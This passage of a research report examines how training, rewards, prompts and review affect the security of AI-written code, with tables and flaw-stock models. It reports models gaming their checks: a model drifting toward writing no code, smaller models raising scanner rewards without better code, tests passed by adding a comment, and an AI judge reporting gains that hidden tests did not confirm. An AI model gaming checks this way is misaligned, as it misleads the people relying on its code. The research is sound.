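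For *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025), GPT-4o wrote about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure Python code covering 431 types of flaw, with an explanation of each flaw. Scanners found problems in 37.4 percent of the supposedly secure versions, and one round of corrections cut that to 12.7 percent. The researchers fine-tuned small models on the explanations and secure versions, then applied preference training only to the tokens that differed within each pair.

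On one security test, scanners flagged 56.3 percent of the original StarCoder2 model's answers. Fine-tuning cut this to 31.6 percent and preference training to 11.4 percent. The share of ordinary tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 33.2 percent to 38.2 percent after fine-tuning and 38.9 percent after preference training.

Standard preference training, which covers all the tokens, left the insecure share at about 32 percent. That fits the results in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025). Fine-tuning there raised the secure share from 70–75 to 84–90 percent, and preference training afterwards added little. When only a few tokens determine whether code is secure, a penalty spread over the whole answer is too weak to help.

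How much preference training reduces a model's ability to solve ordinary tasks depends on the model. For Mistral, the share solved fell from 37.1 to 28.7 percent, almost back to its original level. Without the method's term that protects code outside the differing tokens, StarCoder2's insecure share fell further, to 8.0 percent, but the model solved only 27.4 percent of ordinary tasks. Some of the resulting code was incoherent, which a scanner can wrongly classify as secure. The security scores come from scanners and were measured on different tasks from the functional scores, so they may overstate the gain, as SafeCoder's did.

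### Rewarding secure code

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Nobody has to write a secure answer in advance, but the scorer must be able to recognise one.

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) first trained a model on examples that list the relevant security rules before the code. It then rewarded the model for passing Amazon's CodeGuru scanner, writing working code and answering harmless questions. The scanner never flags an answer without code, so the model drifted towards writing none. To fix this, the researchers gave the full reward only to answers that contained secure code.

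They also compared several methods on the same starting model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. ProSec in the table is a preference-training method.

| Method | Secure by scanner | Secure and working when run | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 48% | 79.9% |
| SafeCoder | 97.9% | 20% | 48.8% |
| ProSec | 52.1% | 56% | 82.3% |
| PurpCode, rules only | 54.7% | 52% | 81.1% |
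| PurpCode, rules and rewards | 98.4% | 52% | 82.4% |

SafeCoder and the full PurpCode training have equally good scanner results. When the researchers ran the code, the model did much worse after SafeCoder training and four points better after PurpCode training. The scores from running the code are all multiples of four, which fits a test of 25 tasks, so PurpCode's improvement may be a single task.

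In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) replaced the scanner with a second model trained to recognise vulnerabilities. They also rewarded answers whose length and structure stayed close to the original model's. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a combined score for security and function rose from 32.5 to 35.8 percent, while the score for function alone fell from 57.3 to 56.3 percent. On the tests that run the code, the combined score rose by only 1.4 points.

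Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, rewarded code that withstood attacks. An AI attacker writes short scripts that call the program with malicious input, a sandbox (an isolated environment) runs them, and fixed rules look for signs that an attack worked. The total reward is

0.5 × share of functional tests passed + 0.5 × security score,

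where the security score is 0 if an attack succeeded and 1 otherwise. An empty program and a working but insecure one would both get 0.5, so the functional tests matter as much as the attacks.

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen model with each type of reward and tested them on tasks kept out of training.

| Source of the security score | Secure and working, 3 billion parameters | Secure and working, 7 billion parameters |
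|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned model | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analysis and learned model | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Executed attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Executed attacks and static analysis | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Executed attacks and learned model | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model's training reward rose steadily. But when the reward came from static analysis or the learned scorer, the smaller model's results on new tasks eventually fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to score higher without writing better code. This is harder to do when the reward comes from attacks, because the program has to run and resist them, but attacks catch only the flaws that the attacker tries and the rules recognise. The rules cover 33 types of flaw.

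### Prompts and checks when the model writes code

Vendors can also take measures after training, most of which work with any model. The easiest is to add a security instruction to the prompt. In *Broken by Default*, a general instruction improved results by an average of four percentage points. Surikov cites research in which detailed advice for each type of flaw cut vulnerabilities by 94.5 percent on one benchmark. To give such advice, the prompt writer has to know which flaws the task is likely to produce, which is easy on a benchmark but harder in ordinary work.

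Models can often detect flaws in review that they don't avoid when writing code. In *Broken by Default*, five models reviewed 89 flawed programs that they had written and detected 70 of them. A separate review step can therefore catch some flaws that a better prompt would not prevent.

Surikov had a second model review each answer, then had the model that wrote the code repair it using the review and the scanners' findings. This cut scanner findings by 29 percent for Opus 4.8, which had the cleanest first drafts, and by 69 percent for Haiku 4.5, which had the worst. But 15 to 22 percent of the repairs introduced a new type of finding, and Surikov didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked.

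Le and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini up to five rounds of repair and used hidden tests to score whether the code was both secure and working. With feedback from executed attacks, the share of answers that were both rose from 61.3 to 86.6 percent. With CodeQL's findings as feedback, it rose by 6.7 points. When the feedback came from an AI judge that read the code, the judge reported a 16-point improvement, but results on the hidden tests did not improve.

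The gains are smaller in real projects. On 186 tasks in full Python repositories, attack feedback raised the share of GPT-5.4's changes that passed the security tests from 20.3 to 25.3 percent. Flaws in full repositories may depend on several files at once, which makes a short attack script less likely to reach them.

### Why a better score may not lower the inflow

The results above show models satisfying a checker without writing secure code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) found security tests that a model could pass by adding a comment and leaving the flaw in place, because the tests search the repaired file for a keyword or an error message.

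If a vendor trains a model against Semgrep, the number of Semgrep warnings per commit will fall faster than the number of flaws. The remaining flaws will be those Semgrep misses, and they will probably last longer because the usual tools don't flag them. An analyst who measures inflow for the forecast should therefore use at least one checker that wasn't used in training.

Gains may also be limited to the types of flaw that the training covered, though in one experiment most of the gain carried over to other types. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* removed from the training pairs every type of flaw that appeared in two of the tests. Scanners then flagged 16.6 percent of StarCoder2's answers on one of those tests, compared with 11.4 percent after full training and 56.3 percent before any training.

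But these are types of vulnerability that scanners can detect. Missing access checks were the most common vulnerability in the vibe-coded applications that Deng and colleagues audited. Whether a check is missing depends on what the application is meant to protect, and a training pair that differs in a few tokens doesn't contain that information. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) shows a similar divide. Models passed 83 percent of its tests for SQL injection but 15 percent of those for cross-site scripting, where avoiding the flaw requires tracking how user input moves through the program.

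General safety training alone won't fill this gap. In *SecureForge* (2026), harmless prompts were more likely than malicious ones to produce vulnerable code, which suggests that developers have trained models more to refuse attackers than to avoid introducing vulnerabilities by accident.

A new model also changes only the code it writes. Suppose it adds half as many flaws per commit as its predecessors, but 40 percent of AI commits still come from older models or from open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The inflow of flaws then falls by 30 percent. If the number of AI commits doubles in the meantime, the inflow is 40 percent higher than before.

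### Android's change of language

The best precedent for prevention is Android's adoption of memory-safe programming languages. Around 2019, the Android team began writing new code in languages such as Rust, which rule out most memory errors, and left most of the old C and C++ code in place. According to Google, memory flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, although most of the code was still in the old languages.

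Google's simulation, described earlier, shows how this can happen. In it, the code base doubles every six years, and over ten years developers move new code to safe languages, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A vulnerability lasts 2.5 years on average. At that rate, new code has 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code, so most of the danger is in recent code.

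Suppose developers write 100 unsafe files a year with one flaw each, and flaws last 2.5 years on average. The number of existing flaws holds steady at 250. If developers cut back to 20 unsafe files a year, the total number of unsafe files ever written keeps growing, but the number of existing flaws falls to 77 within five years and eventually to 50.

The actual drop is too large for this mechanism alone to explain. If the number of other vulnerabilities had stayed the same, memory flaws would have had to fall by 90 percent for their share to go from 76 to 24 percent. With a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, they would have fallen by 86 percent in five years even if developers had added no new ones, and developers were still writing some unsafe code. Google says its work to make the old code safer may have helped. The number of other vulnerabilities may also have grown, which would lower the memory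 share even if no memory flaws were removed.

The comparison with code models is weaker for three reasons. A safe language rejects the dangerous operation every time, whereas training only makes the insecure pattern less likely. The Android team could decide which language its programmers used, but no one can make all the users of old models switch. Android's old flaws disappeared because people kept maintaining the code, which won't happen in abandoned applications.

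The libraries that assistants use offer a closer equivalent. Google describes programming interfaces that make the insecure choice impossible, and reports great success with this approach against cross-site scripting. If a database library refused any query assembled from pasted text, an assistant couldn't use it to write the Copilot query from Data Formulator, however the model was trained.

### Preventing flaws or fixing them faster

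Suppose assistants add 1,000 lasting flaws a year to maintained code, and these flaws have a mean lifetime of 4.11 years (equivalent to the 2.85-year half-life in the worked example). The number of flaws in the code levels off at 1,000 × 4.11 = 4,110. If prevention halves the number added each year, the total eventually falls to 500 × 4.11 = 2,055. Doubling the removal rate halves the mean lifetime, which gives the same total, 1,000 × 2.055 = 2,055.

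The two measures take different times to get there. After a change, the stock after t years is

new steady stock + (old stock − new steady stock) · exp(−t/m),

where m is the mean lifetime after the change. Prevention leaves m at 4.11 years, and faster fixing cuts it to 2.055.

| Years after the change | Inflow halved | Removal rate doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,110 | 4,110 |
| 2 | 3,320 | 2,830 |
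| 5 | 2,660 | 2,240 |
| 10 | 2,240 | 2,070 |
| In the end | 2,055 | 2,055 |

Prevention takes exactly twice as long to reach any given level, because the old flaws still disappear at the old rate. Doing both would bring the stock to about 2,190 after two years and about 1,030 in the long run.

Faster fixing takes more work, however. Developers remove 1,000 flaws a year before the change. If the removal rate doubles, that number rises to 2,000 at first and then falls back to 1,000, whereas with prevention it falls gradually to 500. Reviewers are already the bottleneck in Anthropic's disclosure programme, so a doubled removal rate may be hard to sustain without more people.

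Faster fixing also leaves abandoned code untouched, which holds 720 of the 1,630 flaws in the worked example's steady stock. Halving the inflow of flaws would eventually cut the total stock to about 820, while doubling the removal rate of the lasting flaws in maintained code would cut it to about 1,220.

Expecting to halve the inflow may be too optimistic. In the short tasks of Le and colleagues, attack feedback removed 65 percent of failures, but in full repositories it removed only about 6 percent. If better training and checks cut the inflow by a tenth, the 4,110 flaws would fall to about 3,950 after two years and eventually to about 3,700.

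Preventing insecure code depends on a few companies. Model developers would have to train models on secure code, base rewards on the results of running the code, and report security and functionality on the same tasks. Assistant vendors would have to run checks before they deliver code and move customers off older models. Companies that host open-weight models can add the same checks, but people who run these models on their own machines would have to install the checks themselves.

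Fixing flaws faster depends on many more people than changing how models are trained does, from the maintainers who confirm and repair each flaw to the users who install the new version. Changes to training can start to reduce the number of new flaws without waiting for any of these people, but the number of existing flaws will fall only as fast as they are removed.
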